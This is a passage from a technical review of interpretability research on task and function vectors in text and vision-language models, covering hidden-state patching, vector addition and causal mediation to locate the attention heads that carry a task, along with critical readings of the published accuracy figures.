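They also left one task's demonstrations in the prompt and patched in a vector from another task, to test whether later layers would still use the demonstrations. When the demonstrations called for the last item of a list and the vector for the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. When the demonstrations called for the past tense and the vector for the "-ing" form, it followed the vector 95% of the time. The later layers therefore relied mainly on the patched vector. This comes closer to showing how the model normally works than patching a vector into a prompt without demonstrations does.

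### Six tasks in words and pictures

Luo and colleagues applied the procedure to vision-language models. They used six tasks, each with three versions: pairs of words, pairs of a picture and a word, and a written instruction.

| Task | Example in words |
|---|---|
| Capital of a country | Greece : Athens |
| Currency of a country | Italy : Euro |
| Latin name of an animal | Gray Wolf : Canis lupus |
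| Word for an animal's young | Common Dolphin : calf |
| Colour of a food | Persimmon : orange |
| Flavour of a food | Strawberry : sweet |

In the picture version, a flag or a photograph replaces the first word. Each prompt had five demonstrations, and each task had 30 items for choosing the layer and 100 for testing. For demonstrations in words and a picture as the query, the two runs are

$$h_l = f(p_{\text{text}}), \qquad y = f_{\text{patch}}(x_{\text{image}} \mid h_l)$$

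where $h_l$ is the state at the last delimiter of the text prompt $p_{\text{text}}$ after layer $l$. The patch puts it at the same layer and the corresponding position after the query picture. The researchers used one layer per model for all six tasks, the one with the best average on the 30 items. An answer counted as correct if its first token matched the label.

The models were LLaVA-1.5, Idefics2 and Mantis-Fuyu, a version of Adept's Fuyu further trained on prompts with several images. LLaVA-1.5 received no picture demonstrations because it can't learn from them. The table gives average accuracy in percent on picture queries. Always giving the most common answer among the demonstrations would score 14%.

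| Model | Pictures in the prompt | State from pictures | Words in the prompt | State from words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | – | – | 18 | 32 |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 18 | 20 | 9 | 31 |
| Idefics2 | 43 | 31 | 18 | 51 |

Hidden states copied from text prompts worked on image prompts in all three models, including Fuyu, which has no separate image encoder. The text prompts contain no pictures, so the copied state must carry information about the task that the model can apply to either kind of input.

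### What the averages hide

Idefics2 averaged 51% across the six tasks when patched with the hidden state from a text prompt, against 43% when given picture demonstrations. This lead comes entirely from one task, words for young animals, where the patched model scored 62% and the model with picture demonstrations scored 12%. On the other five tasks, picture demonstrations averaged slightly higher, at 49.4% against 48.2%. They did better on capitals (71% against 61%) and currencies (57% against 40%), and worse on Latin names, colours and flavours.

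Copying a single hidden state worked less well than showing the picture demonstrations that produced it, which suggests that the state did not hold everything the demonstrations had conveyed. When Luo and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with the state, accuracy fell from 43% to 31%. It fell from 57% to 32% for currencies and from 35% to 17% for flavours, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 31%.

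The result also depended on the layout of the prompt. The main experiments marked each item with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". When the researchers used Idefics2's own chat format instead, picture demonstrations still scored 44%, but the state from pictures dropped to 22%. On the colour task, that state's score fell from 39% to 2%, while the model scored 43% with the demonstrations in its prompt. The model evidently still inferred the colour task from the demonstrations, but copying the state at the chosen layer and token no longer made it perform the task. Another layer might have worked, since the researchers chose this one for its average score across all the tasks. The score for states from words changed little, at 54% in the chat format.

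A comparison of all four combinations in Idefics2 shows whether the trouble lies with the source of the state or with the query. The figures are averages in percent:

| Source of the state | Picture as query | Word as query |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 51 | 65 |
| Pictures | 31 | 42 |

Hidden states from word demonstrations did better than those from picture demonstrations for both kinds of query, so a mismatch between word and picture can't be the main problem. Luo and colleagues suggest that picture demonstrations add a recognition step. If the model mistakes one flag for another, the pair it reads doesn't fit the rule, and its summary of the task becomes noisier.

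The gap between 18% for word pairs in the prompt and 51% for the hidden state from those same pairs should also be interpreted with care, because five word pairs followed by a picture make an odd prompt. After pairs such as "Peru : Lima", Idefics2 answered the French flag with "France". This counts as wrong, but the change of format alone may have caused the error.

Three further tasks support this explanation. The researchers picked questions that VQAv2 asks about many images: what kind of food this is, what colour the man's shirt is, and what the man is holding. They removed the question, so that only the demonstrations set the task, and used long written descriptions of images as the text demonstrations. Idefics2 scored 63% with these demonstrations in the prompt and 69% with the hidden state from them patched in instead. This gain of six points, compared with 33 on the original tasks,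 suggests that patching helps most when the prompt would otherwise confuse the model. With picture demonstrations, the model scored 52% from the prompt and 36% from the patched state, which again shows a loss from compressing picture demonstrations into one state.

### States from a language model or an instruction

LLaVA-1.5 was built from the language model Vicuna, and Idefics2 from Mistral. Luo and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same text demonstrations and compared the resulting states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with an average of 0.58 for mismatched states. They then copied the language model's state into the vision-language model, which received a picture as the query. Accuracy was 37% in LLaVA-1.5 and 52% in Idefics2, slightly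 higher than with the vision-language models' own states.

Training on images therefore left these states largely unchanged, and the later layers of the vision-language model can apply a task encoded by a text-only model. This makes sense for the six tasks, because each becomes an ordinary text task once the model has recognised the picture. The result is weaker evidence about tasks that depend on what a picture looks like, such as naming the fruit on the left.

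*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) reports a similar but much smaller effect on reasoning. Vectors extracted from language models raised the average benchmark score from 66.6 to 68.3 in Qwen2.5-VL and from 67.8 to 69.0 in InternVL2.5. For two benchmarks of mathematics with pictures, the vectors came from GSM8K, a set of text-only word problems. These vectors helped slightly more than vectors from the vision-language models themselves. Here too the vector adds something that the model can use with pictures, but a gain of one or two points doesn't show that it contains a whole task.

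Nikankin et al. offer a possible reason why such transfers work. They compared the parts of a model that matter for the same task in text and in images, such as counting words and counting objects, and found that the two sets barely overlapped. The parts that handle the question and generate the answer could still be swapped between the text and image versions without much loss in performance, but the parts that handle the data itself could not. A state at the end of the prompt may lie mostly in the interchangeable parts.

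Instructions also produce usable states. In Idefics2, with capitalisation ignored, the state from a sentence such as "The capital city of the country:" worked about as well as the state from five text demonstrations. The plain average of the two states did 18% better than the demonstration state alone. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction supplies a general definition of the task and the demonstrations clarify the form of the answer.

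The researchers also tried to override a question already in the prompt. They showed the model an image with one question or instruction and patched in the hidden state from a different one. For comparison, they put the new instruction in the system prompt, the part of the input that normally holds general directions. The table shows the percentage of answers that attempted the new task.

| Type of conflict | No intervention | New task in the system prompt | New task patched in |
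|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the image | 10 | 9 | 36 |
| Output format | 15 | 49 | 59 |
| Creative writing | 8 | 6 | 65 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | 15 | 15 | 42 |

In one case the prompt asked for the colour of some letters, the patched state came from "What does the sign say", and the model answered with the text of the sign. But for questions about images it followed the patched state only about a third of the time. GPT-4o judged the answers, and wrong attempts at the new task counted, as did answers that covered both tasks. The text models in the conflict test by Hendel and colleagues followed the patched state far more often, even though that test counted only correct answers. The comparison isn't exact, since an explicit question may be harder to override than a handful of demonstrations, but it suggests that in Idefics2 the answer depends on more than the state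 at one position.

### A task or a type of answer

To find out what the copied states contain, Luo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last delimiter, a colon, in Idefics2. On the capitals task, the state decoded to a token that stands for the colon over roughly the first 50% of the layers, to words such as "headquarters" over the next 40%, and to names of cities over the last 10%. These phases were similar for demonstrations in words and in pictures.

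The curves behind these percentages are less informative than they look. For each task, the researchers chose one word for the input, one for the task and one for the answer, then rescaled the three probabilities to add up to 1. One word therefore always ranks first, even if the model gives all three very low probabilities. Lists of the most probable words from the whole vocabulary don't have this problem. After layer 18, the top word was "headquarters" for capitals, "currency" for currencies and "species" for Latin names, with both text and picture demonstrations. For flavours, the top words were "flavor" and "taste" with text demonstrations, but "yes" and "none" with pictures.

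Words like these may name the type of answer without giving the rule. "Currency" is the type of answer the model should produce, and the top words for colours in text, "yellow", "pink", "green", "purple" and "orange", are just possible answers. On these six tasks, the type of answer would be enough. If the model has recognised the Italian flag and the patched state makes it produce a currency, it can use what it knows about Italy to produce the right one. Each of the six tasks has a different type of answer, so none of the results shows whether the patched state carries the rule or only the type of answer.

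The researchers also mapped the states at layer 23. States from the same task were close together whether they came from words or pictures, while the hidden states of the demonstrations' own words and pictures formed separate groups. This is good evidence that the final state depends little on whether the demonstrations are words or pictures. But states would also group this way if they encoded only the type of answer. Colour and flavour, the two tasks in the lemon example, were not well separated on the map, perhaps because a food's colour and flavour are correlated.

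The text experiments by Hendel and colleagues show that a hidden state can contain more than the type of answer. The first and last items of a list are the same type of answer and both appear in the prompt, but the patched state determined which one the model gave. A similar test with pictures would use the two-fruit photographs described earlier. One set of demonstrations would label the fruit on the left, and the other would label the fruit on the right. If patching made the model switch sides, the state would have to contain a rule about position.

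Luo and colleagues found the summary of the task in the middle layers, but in the odd-one-out experiments, Wang and Li found almost no attention from the last token to the demonstrations in those layers. These findings are also hard to reconcile, although the last token could have collected the information earlier or through other tokens, and the two studies used different models and tasks.

### Adding two task vectors

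If a hidden state contains a task in a simple form, adding the states from two tasks might give a state for both at once. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and on GQA, which uses photographs. Their CLEVR tasks were about an object's shape, colour, material, size or position, or two of these together.

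They took the vector $\theta$ from the last token of a prompt with three demonstrations and a fixed dummy query. Instead of replacing the query's state at that layer, they added the vector to it:

$$\tilde{h}^{\,l} = h^{\,l}_{\text{query}} + \theta^{\,l}, \qquad \theta_{\text{sum}} = \theta_{\text{shape}} + \theta_{\text{colour}}$$

This keeps whatever the state already contained about the query. They compared the sum with a vector from demonstrations of the combined task and with the sum of two randomly chosen attribute vectors. The table shows accuracy in percent for IDEFICS-8B on five of the ten CLEVR combinations, with the spread over three runs.

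| Attributes | Three demonstrations | Combined-task vector | Sum of two vectors | Random sum | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, material | 92 ± 2 | 72 ± 4 | 90 ± 1 | 22 ± 3 | 17 |
| Shape, colour | 83 ± 26 | 97 ± 3 | 76 ± 34 | 41 ± 2 | 17 |
| Colour, size | 76 ± 27 | 85 ± 12 | 63 ± 24 | 44 ± 5 | 17 |
| Shape, position | 80 ± 6 | 69 ± 39 | 67 ± 16 | 39 ± 7 | 20 |
| Size, position | 69 ± 24 | 44 ± 21 | 56 ± 32 | 37 ± 5 | 20 |

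The averages over all ten combinations were 73.5% with demonstrations, 68.5% with the combined-task vector, 66.5% with the sum and 38.6% with the random sum. On average, the sum therefore performed nearly as well as the combined-task vector. The two differed by up to 22 points on single combinations, but most of those differences could be noise because scores had spreads of 20 or 30 points over three runs. The sum beat the random sum in all ten combinations, so that advantage is more reliable. Sums of three vectors also beat random sums on four combinations of three attributes, scoring 52% to 96%.

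The last column gives the layer that worked best for each combination. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of examples for choosing this layer, so the scores may be somewhat too high. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing one layer per model in advance.

On CLEVR, the sums did much worse in the other two models, scoring 14% to 27% in LLaVA-1.5 and 18% to 25% in Qwen2-VL, although the combined-task vectors scored between 35% and 90% in Qwen2-VL. On GQA, the sums came within about four points of the combined-task vectors in all three models.

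The sums failed on CLEVR even though they were similar to the combined-task vectors. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, the cosine similarity was 0.86 to 0.90, higher than the 0.74 to 0.83 in IDEFICS-8B, where the sums worked. One reason for the high similarity may be that all the vectors share a large part $c$ that encodes information other than the attributes, such as the presence of an arrow or the expected form of the answer. If the shape vector is $c + a$ and the colour vector is $c + b$, their sum is $2c + a + b$, which will resemble any other vector that contains $c$, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. Consistent with this, random sums also had similarities of about 0.8 in LLaVA-1.5.

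#### The form of the answers

In the example prompts that Shi and colleagues give, an image appears with a phrase such as "cube" or "red cube", and the answer is "yes" or "no". If all the tasks have this form, the query already specifies what to check, and a vector might only need to convey that the model should answer yes or no. Without demonstrations or a vector, accuracy was zero in most of the reported cases, as one would expect if the model didn't know the answer format. A vector that conveyed only this format could then raise accuracy considerably.

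The random sums are some evidence against this. They also come from yes-or-no tasks, so they should supply the format equally well, but they scored much lower. Their scores are strange, though, because guessing would score 50% if yes and no were about equally common, and the random sums scored below that in every combination of two attributes. Either the model often failed to answer yes or no, or the sums pushed it towards the less common answer. The share of answers that were either yes or no would help to decide between these explanations.

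In two of its results, LLaVA-1.5 appears to have given the same answer every time. The combined-task vector scored 81% on shape and position and 95% on size and position, with no variation over three runs. A model that always said "no" would get these scores if "no" were the right answer 81% and 95% of the time.

Results with few demonstrations give another reason to doubt that the state holds all the task information. On shape and colour in CLEVR, IDEFICS-8B scored 77% with one demonstration in the prompt, but only 32% with the combined-task vector from one demonstration. The scores were 83% and 68% with two demonstrations, and 83% and 97% with three. With one demonstration, the prompt apparently gave the model enough information to answer well, but the state at the best layer did not contain enough to match that accuracy. The rest of the information may have reached the answer another way,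 such as through later attention to the demonstration itself.

### Mappings that one vector cannot carry

Work on text models gives more general reasons why a single vector may be too little. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* puts forward the conjecture that a task vector acts like one demonstration, blended from all the demonstrations in the prompt. The argument uses a simplified transformer without the softmax in attention. Such a model can estimate the mapping from inputs to outputs as a matrix $W$, to which every demonstration contributes. With a single blended demonstration, whose input is $\bar{x}$ and whose output is $\bar{y}$, only this remains:

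$$W = \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^\top, \qquad W x = \bar{y}\,(\bar{x} \cdot x)$$

The result is a multiple of $\bar{y}$ for every query $x$, so the matrix $W$ has rank one. It can't handle a task that runs in both directions, such as switching letters between lower case and capitals. Suppose that $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Both $x$ and $y$ are then multiples of $\bar{y}$, so $y = kx for some number $k$. Applying $W$ twice multiplies $x$ by $k^2$ and must return $x$, so $k$ is 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks that $W$ can perform are therefore copying an item and reversing its sign.

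Tests on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations matched the prediction. Using a task vector, the model converted letters to upper case with 91% accuracy and to lower case with 99%. When the demonstrations mixed both directions, accuracy was still 100% with the full prompt but only 55% with the vector. The patched model could find the right letter, but it chose between upper and lower case almost at random. Task vectors still worked for copying (98%) and antonyms (73%, against 83% with the full prompt), which is consistent with the theory if an antonym resembles a reversed sign.

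Taken literally, however, the theory also rules out a task the vector did well, because a matrix whose outputs all point in one direction couldn't turn 26 letters into 26 different capitals. The real model must get the particular letter from elsewhere, presumably from the query and its own knowledge, while the vector determines what to do with it. This suggests a simpler explanation for the failure on two-way tasks, which is that the right type of answer depends on the query. In a one-way task, "answer with a capital letter" works for every query. Antonyms don't have this difficulty, because the same instruction fits every word.

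All six of Luo and colleagues' tasks run in one direction, so they couldn't reveal whether the vector contains only a type of answer. A test with pictures could mix flags labelled with capitals and city photographs labelled with countries. If the vector contains only a type of answer, a patched model should often name a country instead of a capital, or the reverse.

Longer answers cause a different problem. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) tested 3,096 text tasks on Llama-3-8B, with another language model as the judge. A vector from layer 15 often worked for sorting topics into categories or turning sentences into commands, but it failed at labelling each item in a list, where the model just repeated the items. Answers consistently scored higher for format than for correctness, so the vector often conveyed what an answer should look like without enabling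 the model to find the right one.

One of their tasks was to read a description of a car and write out its colour, city and model as a small structured record. The researchers patched a single vector at the arrow before the record and measured the probability of the right token at six points within it. The average probabilities ranged from 0.00 to 0.55, practically the same as without any vector. Patching a different state at each point, taken from the matching place in the last demonstration, raised the range to 0.42 to 0.93. The model seems to work out each part of the task shortly before needing it. Most tests on vision-language models would miss this. Luo and colleagues scored only the first token on their six main tasks, and Shi and colleagues let the model generate only two tokens.

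A task the model has never encountered may also need a different kind of representation. Yan and colleagues showed mathematically, and in small transformers, that a model can represent familiar tasks as mixtures of task vectors from its training. They proved that when new tasks vary in many more ways than those mixtures can, the model needs representations outside the space of mixtures to predict accurately. One hidden state might still hold a new task, but vectors for colours, capitals and flavours may be a poor guide to where a model would put an arbitrary code such as "7" for yellow things.

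A fixed vector also leaves out part of what the demonstrations do inside each attention head. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* derives an exact expression for the output $u$ of a head at a token of the query:

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would output at that point if it could not attend to the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of its attention that goes to everything else, and $b$ is what the demonstrations contribute to its output. If 40% of the attention goes to the demonstrations, $w$ is 0.6, so $u'$ shrinks to 60% before $b$ is added. Adding a fixed vector can imitate $b$, but it can't shrink $u'$, which differs from query to query.

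In tests on four text models, fixed vectors recovered much of the benefit of demonstrations on word-level tasks and capitalisation, but failed on problems that needed multi-step reasoning. Replaying average values of $w$ and $b$ throughout the model worked better overall. The most important layers and tokens were few and differed between tasks, so a search at one fixed position would miss some of them. The equation holds for any softmax attention, including attention to image tokens. The values of $w$ and $b$ were stable enough to average in text models, but they may vary more when each query is a different picture.

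## Finding the attention heads that carry the task

A hidden state at the answer position is the sum of everything that earlier layers have added there. Copying the whole state can show that it contains the task, but not which attention heads supplied it. To find those heads, researchers change the output of one head at a time and record the effect on the answer.

### Causal mediation

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, worked out the usual procedure. They used text models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and more than 40 tasks, such as antonyms, plurals and capital cities. The procedure is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through one component:

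1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task, and keep the ones it answers correctly. Average each head's output at the answer position over these prompts.
2. Shuffle the labels among the demonstrations, so that they no longer show which answer goes with which input. Record the probability that the model gives to the right answer.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability rises.
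4. Repeat this for every head over many shuffled prompts and tasks, and rank the heads by their average effect.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of the top-ranked heads.

In symbols,

$$\text{effect}(a) = p(y \mid \tilde{P},\, a := \bar{a}^{\,t}) - p(y \mid \tilde{P}), \qquad v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

where $\tilde{P}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the right answer, $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ the average output of head $a$ on task $t$, and $A$ the set of selected heads. The sum $v_t$ is the function vector. To test it, researchers add it to the hidden state at the answer position of a prompt without demonstrations.

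Suppose the task is to name colours, and a shuffled prompt pairs "lemon" with "red", "cherry" with "green" and "leek" with "yellow" before asking about a plum. A second shuffled prompt asks about a carrot. The probabilities of the right answers, "purple" and "orange", might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Plum | Carrot | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled prompt, unchanged | 0.10 | 0.20 | – |
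| Head A replaced | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.20 |
| Head B replaced | 0.12 | 0.20 | +0.01 |
| Head C replaced | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.04 |

Head A comes first. Its output is averaged over prompts about many different foods, so it can't contain the answer for plums in particular. Whatever it adds must help with colour prompts in general. This is an advantage over knocking out the head, which can ruin an answer just as easily by removing information about the plum.

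The procedure can also miss relevant heads. It tests heads one at a time, so two heads that each carry half of the task might both score low. It tests only the answer position, so it overlooks any head that moves task information from a picture to its label. Shuffled labels are still colour words, so a head that conveys only the set of possible answers should do so just as well in the shuffled prompt, and replacing its output should change little.

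Todd and colleagues selected the ten heads with the largest effects from the 448 in GPT-J. Most were in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the labels of the demonstrations. Larger models needed more heads, up to 100 in the largest version of Llama 2. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so 100% would mean full recovery.

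| Model | Shuffled labels | With function vector | No demonstrations | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

Adding GPT-J's average hidden state instead of the function vector gave only 9.5% accuracy on prompts without demonstrations. Selecting a few heads evidently excludes much of the information that interferes with the task.

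For at least some tasks, these vectors contain more than the type of answer. The vector for capitals decodes to words such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that decode to the same top 100 words as the originals. On antonyms, the substitute scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. On capitals, the substitute scored 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the original, so the decoded words may account for much of the effect on that task.

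In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a later study of text models, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how a function vector forms from separate demonstrations. For each demonstration in the prompt, they blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only that demonstration and the query, and recorded the resulting vector. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and had most of that vector's effect on the answers. When some demonstrations fitted two possible tasks, the selected heads gave more attention to those that fitted only one. If vectors also add up this way for pictures, a demonstration that the model misreads would add a wrong vector to the sum.

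### Visual relations in two models

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, applied causal mediation to prompts with pictures. They tested the cross-attention model OpenFlamingo-4B and the adapter model Qwen3-VL-4B. Each demonstration contains a picture and the names of two objects in it, the second of which stands in a certain relation to the first. The prompt never states this relation. If the relation is "above" and the picture shows a lamp above a shoe, the text reads "Q: shoe. A: lamp." After four demonstrations, the model receives a new picture with the name of one object and has to name the object above it.

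In one set of pictures, each picture shows six cut-out objects on a plain canvas. One object is near the centre, four are placed above, below, left and right of it, and the sixth is farther away. The other two sets are photographs from GQA. One has 4,226 photographs and covers seven spatial relations, including "behind" and "next to". The other has 1,413 and covers five relations that the researchers call agentic: carrying, holding, riding, sitting on and wearing.

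The cut-out pictures avoid a weakness of the tasks that Luo and colleagues used, where each task had its own type of answer. With these pictures, the answer is always the name of an object, and the same picture and query object have four different right answers depending on the task. A vector that encoded only the type of answer would not be enough for the model to name the right object.

Fu and colleagues made the uninformative prompts by keeping the pictures and changing the labels so that each of the four relations appeared once among the four demonstrations. The labels still name objects in the pictures, so the prompts lack little besides a consistent relation. One demonstration in each prompt still shows the relation in question, which may make the measured effects slightly smaller.

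They ranked the language model's heads separately for each relation and summed the outputs of the top ten, so the heads used for "above" can differ from those used for "below". Todd and colleagues had used one set of heads for all tasks. In both models, only a small group of heads in the intermediate layers had large effects.

The vector worked best when the researchers added it in the middle of the model, around layer 19 for the cut-out pictures. For the photographs, they later trained the vectors at layer 8. As they increased the number of heads from 1 to 50, accuracy rose quickly, peaked at roughly 6 to 12 heads and then declined. The remaining heads may still carry task information, because the method adds outputs from many layers at a single layer, and some of those outputs may lower accuracy there but not in their usual place. Extracting the vector from prompts with two, four or eight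 demonstrations made little difference.

#### How little the demonstrations helped

The models did poorly on these tasks even with demonstrations. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Pictures | Model | No demonstrations | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-outs | OpenFlamingo | 4.8 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Cut-outs | Qwen3-VL | 19.5 | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Photographs, spatial | OpenFlamingo | 11.8 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
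| Photographs, spatial | Qwen3-VL | 21.6 | 27.4 | 31.6 |
| Photographs, agentic | OpenFlamingo | 21.8 | 36.2 | 41.1 |
| Photographs, agentic | Qwen3-VL | 39.9 | 46.8 | 57.7 |

Each cut-out picture contains five objects besides the query object, so naming one of them at random would score 20%. Qwen3-VL scored about this chance level without demonstrations and only 6.8 points above it with four, while OpenFlamingo stayed well below it. Neither model inferred the relation reliably, so there was little task information for the procedure to find.

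Demonstrations helped much more with the agentic relations, by about 18 points for Qwen3-VL and 19 for OpenFlamingo. But the type of answer is again a problem with these relations. People wear shirts and ride horses, so a model that had learned only to answer with an item of clothing would do better on "wearing".

Fu and colleagues added to the difficulty by averaging over all prompts for a relation, whereas Todd and colleagues used only prompts that the model had answered correctly. At 26.8% accuracy, nearly three quarters of Fu and colleagues' prompts would have ended in a wrong answer. If Qwen3-VL had not picked up "above" from a prompt, its heads' outputs on that prompt can't contribute much information about "above" to the average.

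#### Extracted and trained vectors

Fu and colleagues also trained the extracted vectors. They kept the model frozen, showed it 1,000 cut-out pictures with a query object but no demonstrations, and adjusted each vector to make the right answers more probable. They then tested the vectors on pictures of ten objects that had not appeared before. In a separate test, they combined vectors to handle four new diagonal relations, such as "above left". The results, in percent, were as follows:

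| Test | Method | OpenFlamingo | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | Demonstrations | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| New objects | Extracted vector | 11 | 23.3 |
| New objects | Trained vector | 13.6 | 72.2 |
| New relations | Four demonstrations | 8.1 | 28.7 |
| New relations | Combined vector | 16.8 | 45.1 |

The jump from 23.3% to 72.2% shows that Qwen3-VL can find the object above another one when given a suitable vector at a single layer. The later layers have this ability, but the demonstrations don't activate it. However, the trained vector also contains information learned from 1,000 pictures with known answers, so its success is weak evidence of where the model represents a task that it infers from four demonstrations.

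Only the extracted vector is relevant to that question. In Qwen3-VL, it beat the demonstrations by 2 points and random naming by about 3, but a 2-point gap on 1,000 test pictures may well be noise. Adding the vector for "below" when the right answer is the object above would show whether the extracted vectors contain the relation at all. Training a vector from a random start would show whether starting from the extracted one helps.

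In OpenFlamingo, the extracted vectors for the four relations were almost the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.96. Most of their content must therefore be common to all four, such as the instruction to answer with the name of an object, and this shared content alone could raise accuracy. It could also explain why vectors from the cut-out pictures worked about as well on photographs as vectors from photographs did. Fu and colleagues take that result as a sign that the vectors encode relations in a general form. The similarity doesn't rule out their interpretation, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.94 still differ by about a third of that length, and that difference could encode the relation.

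Qwen3-VL's vectors were much more distinct, with similarities between −0.02 and 0.56. They could differ because they encode different relations, but also because Fu and colleagues selected the heads separately for each relation. Sums over different heads can point in different directions regardless of what they encode.

To combine the vectors, they used a single example with a known answer. Suppose the example shows a lamp above and to the left of a shoe. They added each of the four basic vectors in turn and recorded how probable it made the answer "lamp". The weights were

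$$w_t = \frac{p(\text{lamp} \mid v_t)}{\sum_{s} p(\text{lamp} \mid v_s)}$$

If "above" and "left" each gave 0.30 and "below" and "right" each gave 0.10, the weights would be 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125. The weighted sum then served as the vector for a new picture. Qwen3-VL scored 45.1% this way, which suggests that its later layers can respond to a mixture of relations that no single vector represented. The vectors in the sum were probably the trained ones, since the extracted ones did little better than random naming on new objects. If so, this result also depends on the 1,000 training pictures.

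Fu and colleagues show that the procedure can run on pictures and that a few middle-layer heads have the largest effects, but not that those heads carry a task the model has successfully inferred. Showing that would require a model and a task for which demonstrations make a large difference, such as Qwen2-VL-7B with Rostami's arbitrary labels. Heads can also be chosen without causal mediation. Multimodal Task Vectors, an earlier method for vision-language models, finds them by a learned search, according to *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026). For text models, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a selection method that needs no uninformative prompts, which would be convenient for pictures.

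### Whether words and pictures use the same heads

Luo and colleagues found that a state taken from written demonstrations can make a model do the task on an image. This might happen because the same heads carry the task for text and images, or because different heads produce interchangeable results. Nobody appears to have compared the heads that carry a task when it is demonstrated in text with those that carry the same task when it is demonstrated in images.

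The closest comparison comes from Nikankin et al., who used written questions instead of demonstrations. They built five tasks in matching text and image versions: counting objects, doing sums, naming the colour of an object at a given position, recalling facts and judging sentiment. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, they estimated how much each attention head and neuron at each position contributed to the right answer. For each version of a task, they took the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance, which they call a circuit.

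Overlap here is the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of ten components with five in common would score 5/15, or 33%. After a correction for chance, the average overlap was 18%. It was almost zero at the positions of the data (the picture or the text that replaces it), 12% at the words of the question and 38% at the answer position.

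An overlap of 38% is larger than it sounds, since two sets of equal size with that score share about 55% of their members. The text circuits also contained 7% of all components on average and the image circuits 15%, and sets of different sizes can't reach 100% even if one contains the other. Still, most of the important components at the question differed between the two versions, although the question's words were the same.

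Swapping the components at the question or answer position between the two versions still reduced performance only slightly. The two versions could therefore share a representation of the task even though few of their heads overlap. But the question states the task in these experiments, so the heads used to infer it from demonstrations could overlap more or less.

Conversely, the same heads can produce different vectors for the same task when the prompt format changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested four text models on seven tasks, such as antonyms and plurals. Each task came as open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. A task's function vectors from open-ended prompts were almost perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts. Within one format, the vectors for different tasks had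 an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. Yet causal mediation across formats, with outputs from open-ended prompts inserted into multiple-choice prompts, identified the same heads as before.

The vectors had correspondingly different effects. In one test that called for an antonym of "salty", the vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts instead raised the probability of the beginnings of French antonyms, and the vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of the opening bracket that starts an answer in that format.

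Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the task was the same, whatever the format. These heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the top 20 of each kind had at most four heads in common in any model. Vectors built from the format-independent heads raised "sweet" in all three cases, by 35 to 54 points, though over the full set of tests their effects were usually smaller than those of function vectors from the matching format.

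Function vectors may depend strongly on the form of the output and only weakly on the form of the input, which would reconcile this with the finding by Luo and colleagues that states from words and pictures are close together. Multiple-choice and open-ended prompts require different kinds of output, whereas a colour task requires the same colour word whether the demonstrations show a lemon or name it. To test this with pictures, researchers could compare function vectors extracted from picture prompts answered with a word and from those answered with a letter.

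#### Heads for different tasks on the same pictures

Other studies test whether a model uses different heads for different tasks when the pictures stay the same. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B four tasks on the same 12,000 pictures: answering a question, reading text, writing a caption, and judging whether a caption fits. They changed only the instruction between tasks. They then replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured how far performance fell.

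In both models, a small number of heads mattered most, and for every task these were densest in the middle layers. As the researchers knocked out more of the top-ranked heads, the damage levelled off at around 30 heads in LLaVA-1.5 and 25 in Qwen2.5-VL. Caption matching relied more on early and middle layers, while reading and captioning relied more on middle and late ones.

As with any knockout, the heads that all four tasks share may only move information out of the image tokens. The differences in depth may come from the form of the output, since caption matching needs only "yes" or "no" while captioning needs a sentence.

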